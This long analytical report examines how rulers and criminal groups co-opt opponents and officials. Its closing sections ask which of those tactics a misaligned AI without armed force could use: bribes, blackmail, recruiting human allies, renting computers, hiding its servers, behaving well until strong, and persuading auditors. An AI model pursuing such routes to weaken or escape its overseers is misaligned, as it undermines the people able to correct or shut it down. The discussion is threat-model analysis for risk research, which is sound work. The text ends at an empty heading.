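Samet's *When you come at the king* has some of the best figures on how rarely long-serving rulers lose. It covers elections from 1990 to 2022 in countries where the same authoritarian leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. According to *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a brief on the study from Stanford's CDDRL, there were 286 such elections. Opposition coalitions took part in 58 of them (20 percent), and 28 of the 286 (10 percent) resulted in a turnover.

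The opposition therefore lost at least 30 of the 58 elections with coalitions, and more if parties running alone won any of the 28 turnovers.

If the risk of losing stayed at 10 percent at each election, a ruler would have a 27 percent chance of losing at least one of three elections. The study leaves out rulers who fell before completing ten years, so the rate for all electoral autocracies may be higher.

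Coalitions received a median of 36 percent of the vote, well short of a majority, compared with 13 percent for individual opposition parties. Part of this gap could come from adding together the parties' existing votes, because three parties with 13 percent each would have 39 percent between them. The figures therefore don't show that uniting attracts new voters.

Samet focuses mainly on oppositions that do well but fail to take power. Among elections without a turnover, a moderately strong opposition performance was associated with democratic improvement, but democracy declined sharply as the opposition's vote share approached 50 percent. The decline lasts several years and "become[s] even more pronounced over time".

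A ruler who nearly loses an election knows the next one could be lost, but still controls the police and the courts. An opposition with 20 percent of the vote is less alarming, and the old government can no longer target one that has won. Opposition leaders can't use this pattern to aim for a safe result, because they don't know in advance exactly how many votes they will get.

The evidence linking near-defeats to repression and electoral fraud is somewhat weaker than the evidence linking them to a general decline in democracy. This may be because rulers have other options, such as reducing the number of contested seats or keeping opponents off state media. Researchers also have difficulty telling which opposition losses were genuine. If the opposition officially received 48 percent of the vote, it may have won before the ruler changed the count. A ruler willing to do that may have been more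 likely to repress opponents afterwards, even if the result had not been close.

### Cambodia from 2012 to 2018

Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, kept the opposition divided through the 2000s, and the strongest opposition party won only 22 percent of the vote in 2008. In 2012 two opposition parties merged to form the Cambodia National Rescue Party. Hun Sen was still confident enough to pardon one of its leaders, Sam Rainsy, and let him return from exile before the July 2013 election.

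The new party nearly won. *Reassessing Cambodia's Patronage System(s) and the End of Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020) reports that, despite widespread irregularities, the official result gave the opposition 44 percent to the ruling party's 49 percent. The opposition alleged fraud, refused to take its seats and organised protests. Security forces fired on protesters in January 2014, but Hun Sen also made concessions that helped end the crisis, including a reform of the election commission.

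The larger crackdown began in 2015, when Hun Sen's bodyguards beat opposition lawmakers in public and he withdrew Rainsy's pardon. His government then hired a polling firm, which found that the opposition had become even more popular since 2013. After the opposition also did well in the 2017 local elections, the authorities arrested its leaders or drove them into exile, and dissolved the party. Hun Sen's party faced no serious challenger in 2018 and won every seat.

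This sequence fits Samet's argument, but the regime had warnings besides the 2013 result. It acted most harshly after a poll and a local election suggested that it might lose in 2018. A single popular party that had never joined a coalition could have provoked the same response. The merger seems to have mattered mainly because it helped the opposition become strong enough to threaten the regime.

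The regime could also act on its fear. In The Diplomat's interview *Neil Loughlin on Cambodia's Coercive State* (2025), Loughlin, a researcher, attributes the regime's survival to its concentration of coercive power. Besides shooting at protesters, the regime used surveillance and lawsuits and denied opposition supporters educational opportunities. Kem Sokha, the party's other main leader, was still under house arrest when the interview appeared.

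### How partners made their promises credible in Kenya and Malaysia

Kenya's opposition ran several candidates against President Daniel arap Moi in 1992 and 1997 and lost both times. In 2002 the constitution barred Moi from running again, and he chose Uhuru Kenyatta as the ruling party's candidate. Raila Odinga, who had joined the government and wanted the nomination, left with other disappointed politicians. They formed the National Rainbow Coalition with opposition parties, and its candidate, Mwai Kibaki, won with about 62 percent of the vote.

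The partners had agreed to share cabinet posts equally between Kibaki's allies and Odinga's, and to create the post of prime minister for Odinga. But they had no way to enforce this agreement once Kibaki was president.

In *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa* (2013), Leonardo Arriola argues that such alliances can form despite weak promises because an opposition leader with enough money can pay politicians from other ethnic groups for their support before the election. Those politicians then depend less on what the leader does afterwards, as in the last row of the table above.

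Opposition alliances usually have to get their money from business, and business owners are reluctant to give it if the government controls their access to credit. Arriola argues that financial reforms in Kenya loosened this control, while Cameroon's government kept more of it. Kenyan businesspeople could therefore finance an opposition alliance with less fear of losing their loans. But they may also have given more in 2002 because they expected Kibaki to win, in which case some of the money resulted from the ruling party's weakness.

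Advance payments can hold an alliance together until election day, but they don't give partners a reason to stay afterwards. Kibaki did not make Odinga prime minister. The coalition broke up in 2005 before a referendum on a new constitution, in which the two men took opposite sides. Politicians from the coalition told Wahman that junior partners' presidential ambitions had also helped break it up.

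Malaysia's opposition leaders found it harder to trust each other. As prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad had dismissed his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, in 1998, and Anwar then went to prison. By 2018 Anwar was in prison again, on charges brought by a later government, and Mahathir had left the ruling party over a corruption scandal. Their parties now needed each other to defeat the ruling party.

In January 2018 their alliance, Pakatan Harapan, announced that Mahathir would be its candidate for prime minister and Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah Wan Ismail, its candidate for deputy. The alliance would seek a royal pardon for Anwar, who would later replace Mahathir. It also divided the seats in peninsular Malaysia among its members, who campaigned there under a single logo.

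Elvin Ong argues in *Opposing Power* (2022) that opposition parties build alliances when their leaders see that the regime is vulnerable and that they can't defeat it without one another. This mutual dependence also made Mahathir's promise more believable. His party won only 13 of the alliance's 113 seats, so he needed Anwar's party to govern. Anwar received his pardon within a week of the election.

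Mahathir's promise to hand over power to Anwar was harder to enforce because the agreement set no firm date. In February 2020 Mahathir resigned, most of his party left the alliance, and the government fell before Anwar could take over. Anwar became prime minister only after the next election, in 2022.

Malaysia also shows that the broadest coalition does not always do best. In 2013 a united opposition that included the Islamist party PAS won about 51 percent of the vote but only 89 of the 222 seats. In 2018 PAS ran separately and the opposition coalition won, but by then the corruption scandal and Mahathir's defection had damaged the ruling party.

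### Hungary's single opposition party

In Hungary, a broad opposition coalition failed and a new party then succeeded. The United for Hungary alliance lost heavily in 2022, when Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its partner won 54 percent of the vote. On 12 April 2026, the Tisza Party defeated Fidesz and its partner with about 53 percent of the party-list vote to their 39 percent. Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, had belonged to Fidesz until 2024.

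Most of the other opposition parties withdrew before the election to avoid splitting the vote, which mattered because 106 of the 199 seats go to whoever finishes first in a district. They did not negotiate joint lists or a shared cabinet with Magyar's party, Tisza. Tisza had won nearly 30 percent in the European election of June 2024 and then passed Fidesz in independent polls. Most of the older parties had too little support to win seats, so they had little left to bargain with and little to lose by withdrawing.

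Voters had therefore largely united behind Tisza before the other parties did. This supports Wahman's view that coordination often follows signs that the ruler can lose. It is also a counterexample to the Carnegie Endowment's judgment, in a 2024 analysis, that elections over the previous decade supported the case for broad coalitions. A new party can bring opposition voters together without bargaining over a joint leader, though few new parties grow this quickly.

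Local organisation may explain part of Tisza's growth. A Stanford FSI brief emphasises the party's "Islands", local groups that drew in people who had stayed out of politics because of fear and despair. There were none 18 months before the election and more than 2,500 by election day. The brief argues that neither Orbán's unpopularity nor Magyar's charisma can explain how the opposition built such a strong campaign so fast.

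The electoral system that had helped Fidesz then worked against it. Tisza won 141 seats, or 71 percent of the total, enough to change the constitution without votes from other parties.

### What the winners do with power

An opposition that wants fair elections so that it can win may lose interest in them once it governs. Leonid Kuchma won Ukraine's presidency in 1994 after the government had closed a television station that supported him. By the time he left office in 2004, his own government was censoring the media. Wahman found no clear difference in democratic progress between newly elected governments and re-elected ones.

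Coalitions that parties form only to win an election may be especially unlikely to give up the old government's advantages, because a president who expects partners to leave before the next election has more reason to keep control of state media and the election commission. Kenya's 2007 election, the first after its governing coalition collapsed, had serious irregularities, and more than 1,000 people died in the violence that followed.

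Ghana's New Patriotic Party had already competed in several elections before it won in 2000, and it depended less on a temporary alliance. It abolished media laws that it could have used against its opponents. Slovakia's coalition, which took office in 1998, also made reforms, but it needed them to join the European Union. Slovakia's case supports Levitsky and Way's argument that ties to the West affect what a new government does.

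In *Portents of Pluralism*, a more hopeful study of 158 regimes between 1975 and 2004, Brownlee found that competitive authoritarian regimes were no more likely than others to lose power, but that democracy was significantly more likely to follow when they did. This doesn't contradict Wahman's finding, because Brownlee compares what follows different kinds of authoritarian regime, while Wahman compares new governments with ones that stayed in office. A history of real competition may help democracy even if a particular change of government does little for it.

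Hungary's new government has so far moved towards restoring democracy. Carothers (2026) gave it a broadly positive review in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, four months after Magyar took office. The government had closed an office that Fidesz used to intimidate civic groups and created an agency to recover stolen public assets. Carothers points out that it has unusual power to carry out reforms because it governs alone with a two-thirds majority.

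That majority also leaves few people able to stop Magyar. Heitzer (2026) describes him in *Ungarn* as dismantling Orbán's system with its own tools, including removing loyalists up to the country's president. Some of this may be necessary, since Fidesz designed the system to keep its influence after losing office. De Kergolay argues in *Hungary After Orbán* that the real test is whether the government builds a political system that no leader can capture again. Tisza has no coalition partners that might leave the government, but that also means no partner can block a law designed to keep Tisza in power.

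## How criminal and insurgent groups co-opt officials without a state

A drug cartel or rebel army that wants to win over a mayor has to rely on money, jobs in firms it controls, votes it can influence, damaging information and force. Unlike a ruler, it can't offer a ministry, a licence or a share of the public budget, or have the courts punish a mayor who refuses. Even so, such groups have captured town councils and helped to elect national legislators.

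A ruler is often satisfied if opponents stay quiet, but a criminal group usually needs an official to do something for it, such as award a contract or ignore a shipment.

### Silver or lead

Colombian drug traffickers often sent new judges and officials the message "Plata o plomo?" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, model what happens when a group can use both. An official earns a wage *w*. Doing the group a favour costs the official *c*, which includes guilt, the trouble of keeping the deal secret and the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p*. The official accepts if

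*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*, which simplifies to *b* ≥ *c* − *p*.

A group can offer a smaller bribe if it makes a worse threat. In this example with invented numbers, the wage is 10, the favour costs the official 6 and the group gains 5 from it. One official in five refuses every offer, and punishing a refusal costs the group 3.

| | Bribe only | Bribe plus a threat worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bribe that works | 6 | 2 |
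| Official's payoff from accepting | 10 + 6 − 6 = 10 | 10 + 2 − 6 = 6 |
| Official's payoff from refusing | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Group's expected gain | 80% of (5 − 6) = −0.8 | 80% of (5 − 2) − 20% of 3 = 1.8 |

The threat of punishment makes it worthwhile to bribe an official whom the group would otherwise leave alone because the favour would cost more than it is worth. The group has to pay a bribe every time an official accepts, but it has to carry out a punishment only when one refuses. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that officials believe the threat, but in practice a group may first have to use violence to make it credible.

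Threats also discourage capable people from holding office. If groups could only offer bribes, office would still be worth 10, and a capable person who could earn 8 in business would take the job. With threats, office is worth 6 whether the official gives in or not, so that person stays in business. The model measures ability by private earnings and leaves out public spirit, which might keep some able people in office despite the danger. But its prediction has some support. Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2018), in *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics*, cite several studies which found that politicians in parts of Italy under criminal control had poorer earning prospects outside politics.

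The punishment can be nonviolent. Dal Bó and colleagues include lawsuits and smear campaigns, which helps explain why they think legal immunity can sometimes reduce corruption. Where courts are weak, a group can use false accusations to threaten honest officials, and immunity removes that threat. It also protects corrupt officials, so it does more harm where the courts work well.

Higher pay might also help, because officials who would lose their jobs if caught have more to lose when the jobs pay well. A raise would therefore increase *c*, even though the wage itself cancels out of the inequality above. If *c* rose from 6 to 8 in the example, the group would have to double its bribe to 4 or make a threat worth 6.

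Evidence from Italian local government suggests that criminal groups turn to threats when politicians are paid more. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and that criminal groups attacked them more. The higher pay changed how politicians behaved in office rather than attracting better ones. Attacks jumped at the threshold where pay increased, which makes it less likely that some other difference between towns explains the rise. A summary by the American Economic Association, whose journal published the study in 2026, concludes that a lasting anti-corruption policy must also keep officials safe.

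### Mafia votes in Sicily

A group that can deliver votes gives politicians another reason to cooperate. The Christian Democrats led Italy's governments from 1946 to 1992, and the Communists were their main rivals for most of that time. De Feo and De Luca (2017), in *Mafia in the ballot box*, reasoned that if the Sicilian Mafia was selling votes to the Christian Democrats, it would sell more when the Communists gained ground elsewhere in Italy, because each vote would then be worth more.

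One study compared 80 Sicilian municipalities that the police had listed as Mafia strongholds with the island's other 290 over twelve elections. Between 1958 and 1983, the Christian Democrats' lead over the Communists outside Sicily shrank by about 17 percentage points. In a simple comparison, a change of that size raised the Christian Democrats' vote share in the strongholds by 3.5 points relative to other towns.

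But the police list dates from 1987, so some towns may have become Mafia strongholds because the party had protected the Mafia there. De Feo and De Luca therefore used a map of the Mafia from 1900, before the party existed, to predict where the Mafia would later be strong. This raised the estimate to about 13 points. They suggest that the simple comparison gave too low an estimate partly because the list was crude and partly because the party may have sought the Mafia's help where the party was weakest.

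The size of the effect is uncertain because the two estimates, 3.5 and 13 points, are far apart. The larger estimate also holds only if towns with a Mafia presence in 1900 had no other reason to respond differently to the Communists' rise. In Senate elections, the effect had the same sign but was not statistically significant. De Feo and De Luca point out that in lower-house elections, extra votes in Sicily could make up for losses elsewhere, but the Senate's rules worked differently.

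In return, the Mafia seems to have received building work. As the national race tightened, construction's share of the workforce grew 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points more in the strongholds than elsewhere. The average share was 12 percent. This result disappeared when De Feo and De Luca compared each stronghold directly with its neighbours, possibly because the work spilled over into nearby towns. Leonardo Messina, a former mafioso, told a parliamentary committee that "the ultimate goal is public procurement contracts".

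The Mafia had no fixed loyalty to the Christian Democrats. Between 1958 and 1961 it supported a regional coalition that kept them out of office. Messina did not mind when politicians denounced the Mafia at rallies, because he judged them by what they did afterwards.

De Feo and De Luca argue that fear of reprisals let the Mafia influence people outside the organisation as well as its own members. Churches and trade unions also deliver votes, but mainly from their own members. Violence also helped the Mafia enforce bargains over votes, which no court would uphold.

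### Murders before elections

Alesina and colleagues studied 452 people outside criminal groups whom the Sicilian Mafia killed between 1945 and 2013. The Mafia killed an average of 0.7 politicians, party workers or trade unionists a year, and about one more in the twelve months before a national election than at other times. Killings of police officers and business owners did not rise significantly before elections, so the increase was not part of a general wave of Mafia violence.

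Records of all homicides since 1887 show a similar pattern in Sicily, Calabria and Campania, the three regions where organised crime has long been strongest. Violence rose when the national race was close under proportional representation, and was concentrated in closely fought districts under a later system based on single-member districts. The exception was the Fascist dictatorship, when only one party could run and killing a candidate could not change the result.

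One additional political murder in a municipality reduced the left's vote share there by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The Mafia chose where to kill, so this estimate may be biased. If the murders occurred mainly in towns where the left was gaining support, the true effect would be larger.

Mafia killings also changed what surviving politicians said. Alesina and colleagues searched about 300,000 pages of parliamentary debates for references to the Mafia by members elected in Sicily. Mafia killings before an election generally led members to mention it more in the next parliament, but killings of political figures led them to mention it less. Both effects were stronger among left-wing members, who were the most likely future victims. The Twitter followers of jailed Saudi critics faced much less risk and did not fall silent in this way.

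The Mafia may have struck before the vote because it already knew, from its relationship with national parties, which ones opposed it. Many local politicians in Italy run on lists that no national party backs, and Alesina and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on them increase mostly after local elections. Criminal groups may be waiting to find out whether a new council will oppose them.

### What a captured council provides

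A criminal group can gain the use of a public budget by capturing a local council. Since 1991 the Italian government has been able to dissolve a council if it finds links between elected officials and organised crime. Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco, in *Organized Crime, Captured Politicians, and the Allocation of Public Resources*, treated each dissolved council as captured from its election until its dissolution. They compared its budgets with those of other councils and with the same town's budgets in earlier years. Their data cover 1,350 municipalities in Calabria, Campania and Sicily between 1998 and 2016.

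Captured councils put a larger share of their investment into construction and waste management, two industries in which the mafias have many interests, without spending more in total. These industries normally received 34 percent of investment, and capture raised that share by about 5 percentage points, or 14 percent. Captured councils also collected about 20 percent less of the waste tax they were due, although this result weakened when Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco allowed for separate trends in each province.

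According to the official reports on these cases, elected officials themselves belonged to a criminal organisation in about 27 percent of them. In Nardodipace, in Calabria, a local mafioso's son had been deputy mayor. More often, the group influenced officials from outside. The mayor of Gricignano di Aversa, near Naples, had promised a clan financial benefits in return for votes, and a clan in Seminara bought votes directly. Threats were less common, although in Africo criminals had repeatedly intimidated councillors.

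These cases may not be typical, because the study can identify only groups that the authorities detected. A more careful group might avoid investigation by making smaller changes to the budget.

### Armed groups and the officials they need

Colombia's paramilitaries influenced national politics. Landowners had sponsored many of these groups to fight left-wing guerrillas, and in 1997 the groups formed a federation, the AUC. According to Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos in *The Monopoly of Violence*, paramilitaries may have heavily influenced the elections of up to a third of the legislators who won seats in 2002 and 2006.

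Senators who drew more of their votes from areas with a strong paramilitary presence were more likely to support two clauses in the law on disbanding the AUC. These clauses reduced sentences for former fighters and ruled out extraditing them. These senators were also more likely to be arrested later. Of the 20 who depended most on votes from such areas, courts had found two guilty of paramilitary links by May 2009. The authorities had arrested five others, two of whom were not found guilty, and were investigating three more.

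Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a government has less reason to eliminate an armed group that brings it votes. Paramilitaries tended to persist where they had delivered votes to President Álvaro Uribe, especially in places where he would otherwise have done badly. The argument doesn't require a pact between them, and Acemoglu and colleagues know of no direct evidence of one. Uribe also extradited 14 paramilitary leaders to the United States. Acemoglu and colleagues are cautious about causation too, because voters in these areas may have chosen to support the paramilitaries' allies. But the arrests, and reports of coercion and vote rigging, suggest that changing opinions were not the whole explanation.

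The paramilitaries' main enemy, the guerrilla group FARC, did not systematically affect election results, but it could drive officials out. In June 2002 it ordered 463 of Colombia's 1,098 mayors to resign under threat of kidnapping or death, offering them only safety in return. Dal Bó and colleagues report that two months later 222 of them, or 48 percent, had resigned and two mayors had been killed. Such a threat can force officials out with few resources, but getting them to stay and cooperate for years is harder.

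The Taliban combined threats with offers before they took Kabul in August 2021. Their commanders, often working through tribal elders, promised safety and sometimes money to Afghan officials and soldiers who gave up their posts. The Taliban had also been assassinating people who worked for the government. As American troops left, officials had less reason to fear that the government would survive to punish them for surrendering, which lowered *c* in the model above. Each surrender also made the remaining officials and soldiers less confident that others would fight. Afghan forces were also losing ground militarily, so it is hard to say how many officials the Taliban won over and how many had been defeated.

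A deal with an official can also end when that official leaves office. Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley argue in *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?* (2018) that state police and prosecutors protected some traffickers while the PRI controlled the state governments. When an opposition party won a governorship, it replaced many of these officials, and traffickers no longer knew who would protect them. They built private armies to defend their territory and later used these armies to seize territory from rivals.

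Alesina and colleagues cite Melissa Dell's finding that drug violence increased in Mexican municipalities after they elected mayors from the PAN, the party leading the war on drugs. Traffickers may have lost the protection of local officials, but a simpler explanation could also fit, that the crackdown itself set off the fighting.

### Montesinos's bribes

The most detailed record of what it costs to bribe officials comes from Peru in the 1990s. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, legislators and the owners of television channels. He kept receipts and secretly filmed many of the payments. Because he held state power, he could spend public money and use the courts and the intelligence service against people who refused his bribes, so his success doesn't show what a group without a state could achieve.

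Montesinos's records are still useful for comparing the sizes of bribes. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) that television owners received by far the largest, typically many times what a legislator received. Judges received somewhat less than legislators. Montesinos paid one channel more than he paid all the opposition politicians he bribed combined.

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so if one legislator asked for too much, he could approach another. But a single independent channel could expose him to the whole country, so he needed nearly all of them, and each owner could demand a high price. Owners may also have received larger bribes partly because they were already rich and a legislator's bribe would not have tempted them.

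Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, had not bought off one small cable channel. In September 2000 it broadcast a recording of him paying an opposition legislator to change sides, and Fujimori's government collapsed within months.

### What depends on violence

Money, votes and information can each influence officials without any force, but violence makes all of them more effective:

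| Resource | What it can do alone | What violence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy favours from officials who are willing to sell | Lowers the price and discourages officials from taking a bribe and doing nothing |
| Votes | Win support for a politician from members, relatives and employees | Moves people who would prefer another party |
| Information | Let the group blackmail officials, including those it has already bribed | Discourages witnesses from exposing the group |

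The Italian reports suggest that mafias often capture councils through membership, money and votes, without explicit threats. But everyone involved knew what the mafias had done to others, so a councillor might give in without receiving a threat that an investigator could find. The reports therefore can't show how well the same offers would work for a group with no history of violence.

A criminal or insurgent group without a state would have particular trouble making officials keep their side of a bargain. It could pay them in instalments and stop if they failed to deliver, which would work best for favours they repeat every month. Blackmail is riskier, because the evidence usually incriminates both sides. Peru's intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos recorded himself bribing people, which gave him power over them until one of the recordings helped to bring him down.

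### Dissolving captured councils

Italy's law on dissolving councils targets ties between officials and criminals, and the government doesn't have to prove a crime. The government dissolved the council of Bovalino, in Calabria, partly because a mafia boss had been a guest of honour at the wedding of a politician's close relative. A commission investigates for up to three months, and then the cabinet decides. If it dissolves the council, outside commissioners run the town for roughly two years before new elections.

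A government could use the power to remove elected councils on such evidence to get rid of its opponents. In *Organized Crime and Economic Growth*, Fenizia and Saggio (2023) cite a study that found governments were no more likely to dissolve councils with opposition mayors.

Fenizia and Saggio compared towns where the government had dissolved the council with similar towns where it had not. Nine years later, there were 16.9 percent more jobs and 9.4 percent more firms than there would otherwise have been. Industrial property prices also rose 15 percent, which suggests that the new jobs were not just informal work that employers had begun to declare. Firms that had won public contracts under the old council tended to shrink, and new firms entered industries such as construction and waste disposal.

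When the government dissolved councils for reasons unrelated to the mafia, the economic effects were much smaller, so the benefits don't seem to come simply from putting outside administrators in charge.

*Neutralizing the Tentacles of Organized Crime* (Baraldi, Papagni and Stimolo, 2022) found that violence against politicians fell between 2010 and 2019 in towns whose councils were dissolved. The effect lasted for two rounds of elections, and violence also fell in neighbouring towns. Higher pay for officials, by contrast, led criminal groups to replace bribes with violence. A raise makes an official harder to bribe but leaves the same contracts to fight over, while dissolution may persuade a group that influencing the council is no longer worth the effort.

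After a dissolution, voters elected politicians who were younger, better educated, and more often women or new to politics. The candidates who ran had not changed in these ways. Suitable people in these towns were already running, and the mafia's influence over voters may have kept them out of office. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, by contrast, threats lower the quality of officials by discouraging able people from seeking office.

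Italy still uses the law regularly, and Newsday (2024) reported that a court ruling upholding the dissolution of the council in Neviano, Puglia, barely made the news. But removing a council doesn't always remove the group behind it. Italy dissolved councils 245 times in 194 municipalities between 1991 and 2016, and 43 of those municipalities went through it more than once. Fenizia and Saggio found no significant economic gain in towns that re-elected politicians from the dissolved council.

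## Which of these tactics an AI without armed force could use

Criminal groups can influence officials without holding office, but they can usually resort to violence. Some AI safety writers imagine an AI system that holds no office and cannot use violence. The system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it tries to weaken the people who could restrict it or switch it off. The evidence on this case is indirect and comes from what rulers and armed groups needed to manage their opponents, and from tests of current AI systems.

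The table compares the main tactics by what they require. The comparison is this report's inference and does not come from any study. "Helps" means a tactic can work without the item but takes fewer resources or is more reliable with it.

| Tactic | Legal authority | Stream of benefits | Believable threat | Record of kept promises | Knowledge of whom to approach | Possible without office or force? |
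|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats for opponents in a legislature | Yes | Yes | No | Helps | Helps | No |
| Legal status for some opponents only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps | Helps | No |
| Cabinet posts for opponents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Helps | No |
| Public money for loyal towns | Yes | Yes | Yes, of losing the money | Yes | Yes | Only with private money |
| Punishing prominent critics | Helps | No | Yes | Yes, that people who keep quiet are safe | Yes | Only by damaging reputations |
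| Funding an association or recruiting its leaders | Helps | Yes | Helps | Helps | Yes | Yes |
| Paying one party to break a boycott | No | Yes | No | Helps | Yes | Yes |
| Bribing officials | No | Yes | Helps | Helps | Yes | Yes |
| Blackmail | No | No | Yes | Yes, that the secret stays secret | Yes | Yes |

In Arriola and colleagues' model, a president divides opponents by giving them hope of cabinet posts, without threatening anyone. Only an office-holder can hand out ministries, but an AI with money could offer a private grant instead, for example to whichever of two campaign groups stayed out of an alliance. The groups would have little reason to believe the offer unless the AI had paid out before.

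Private actors have no good substitute for licensing. Legal parties in Egypt and Morocco were careful partly because the state could take away their status and arrest members of banned groups. If nobody enforces a ban, the banned group keeps organising. A social media company can close its critics' accounts without calling the police, but the critics can move to another platform.

Much of the evidence on tactics that need no legal authority comes from actors who also had force. The Polish police recruited some priests through terror, and Montesinos could use the courts and the intelligence service against people who refused his bribes. We don't know how many priests or judges would have accepted the same offers from someone they had no reason to fear.

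### Gaining money and allies

Some writers on AI risk argue that a large population of AI systems could overcome its lack of armed force. Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it. By one estimate, the developer of the first AI with broadly human abilities could use the hardware that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If the copies had the skills of well-paid professionals, they could earn money through research or trading and use it to rent more computers.

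Money would also help AI systems recruit people. In this argument, the systems might win allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once AI was in charge. Human allies could own buildings and sign leases, which would give the systems somewhere to run outside their developers' control. People trying to switch off the servers might struggle to find the right ones if human owners had registered them. The systems might also behave well until they were strong enough to act together.

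The argument assumes that many AI systems would share a goal and cooperate. Otherwise, systems working for rival companies and governments might expose one another. AI systems would face a coordination problem like the one that holds back human opposition groups, although copies of one model might predict one another's actions more easily.

The account also ends with the systems acquiring weapons or gaining control of other people's. Money and allies are therefore a route to force, and the account gives little reason to think that an AI could keep human opponents divided for decades with payments alone.

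### Why the giver has to last

Co-optation works only if the giver can withdraw the benefits and the opponent expects the giver to be around to keep providing them. An AI may have trouble creating that expectation, since its developer can retrain it, replace it or shut it down.

In an invented example, an official will help a secret patron only if the expected payments total at least 20, mostly to make up for the risk of losing a career. A ruler with a 99 percent chance of surviving each month can expect to make 100 monthly payments (1 ÷ 0.01), so 0.2 a month is enough. An AI with an 80 percent chance of surviving each month can expect to make only 5 (1 ÷ 0.20), so it has to pay 4 a month, twenty times as much.

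The AI could instead pay the full 20 in advance, but the official could then keep the money and report the AI. A mafia discourages this with violence. An AI already running somewhere its developer couldn't reach would be more likely to survive and could pay less, so the first allies would probably be the most expensive.

An AI may gain more power over people by providing useful services than by giving them money. If a town relied on an AI system to process welfare claims, it would suffer quickly if the system worked badly, much as Mexican towns suffered when the PRI cut their funds. But the PRI's threat worked because the towns had few other sources of money. Customers of an AI company can often switch to a competitor, and the company, rather than the AI, normally decides whom to serve. The danger would be greater if most organisations depended on a few systems they could not easily replace.

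An AI could use blackmail without violence, and even if it didn't expect to operate for long, because publishing a secret takes only a moment. But the victim could report the threat, and the developer might then shut the AI down. Blackmail would work least well against officials with little to hide.

### How persuasive current systems are

Persuasion might reduce the need for payments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. These are the average changes in opinion, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political:

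| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The AI systems had an advantage mainly because they could write so much so quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on their accuracy, and participants could rarely tell when a claim was false.

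The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm.

Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. An AI would therefore probably have to keep talking to the people it persuaded. It would also lack a ruler's hold over a co-opted politician, because a politician who was only persuaded loses nothing by changing their mind.

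People may not agree to such conversations outside a paid study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this changed opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation changed it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

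A chatbot that raised the subject itself might have had a larger effect, but users would have been more likely to notice. A one-point change could also matter in a close election if millions of people used the same chatbot, though changing people's views on one policy would not necessarily change their votes.

Open persuasion works less well when people know the chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)* tested a notice that told users that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showed them its exact instructions. The notice reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, whereas a simple label had little effect. This defence would be harder to use against a misaligned system, because its developer might not know its purpose and so could not disclose it.

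Several writers doubt that the laboratory results carry over to politics. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see it working, and we don't. Simon (2026) accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that AI can persuade people, but thinks real influence may be harder to achieve.

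*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026) places AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional across all forms of persuasion, including building relationships and shaping what a whole society believes. It notes that the donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment were fractions of a pound. But it also describes a covert study on Reddit in which AI accounts changed minds more often than about 98 percent of human users did. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. They posted in a forum where people ask others to challenge their views, which may explain why covert persuasion did so much better there than in the eight-week experiment.

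The sceptics' evidence is mostly about the public, but an AI might need to persuade only a few well-placed people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could sway its auditors. Their participants were strangers with little at stake, whereas an auditor has training, colleagues and a reason to be suspicious. Neither their experiments nor the eight-week study tested persuasion on people in that position.

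Institutions may also slow down an AI, no matter how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to check users' identities more strictly as AI improves, which would make it harder for a system to reach its targets. Winning over one official may achieve little if a decision also needs a committee's approval or a vote. These procedures protect less well if the same AI system advises everyone involved.

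### Pressure from fake accounts

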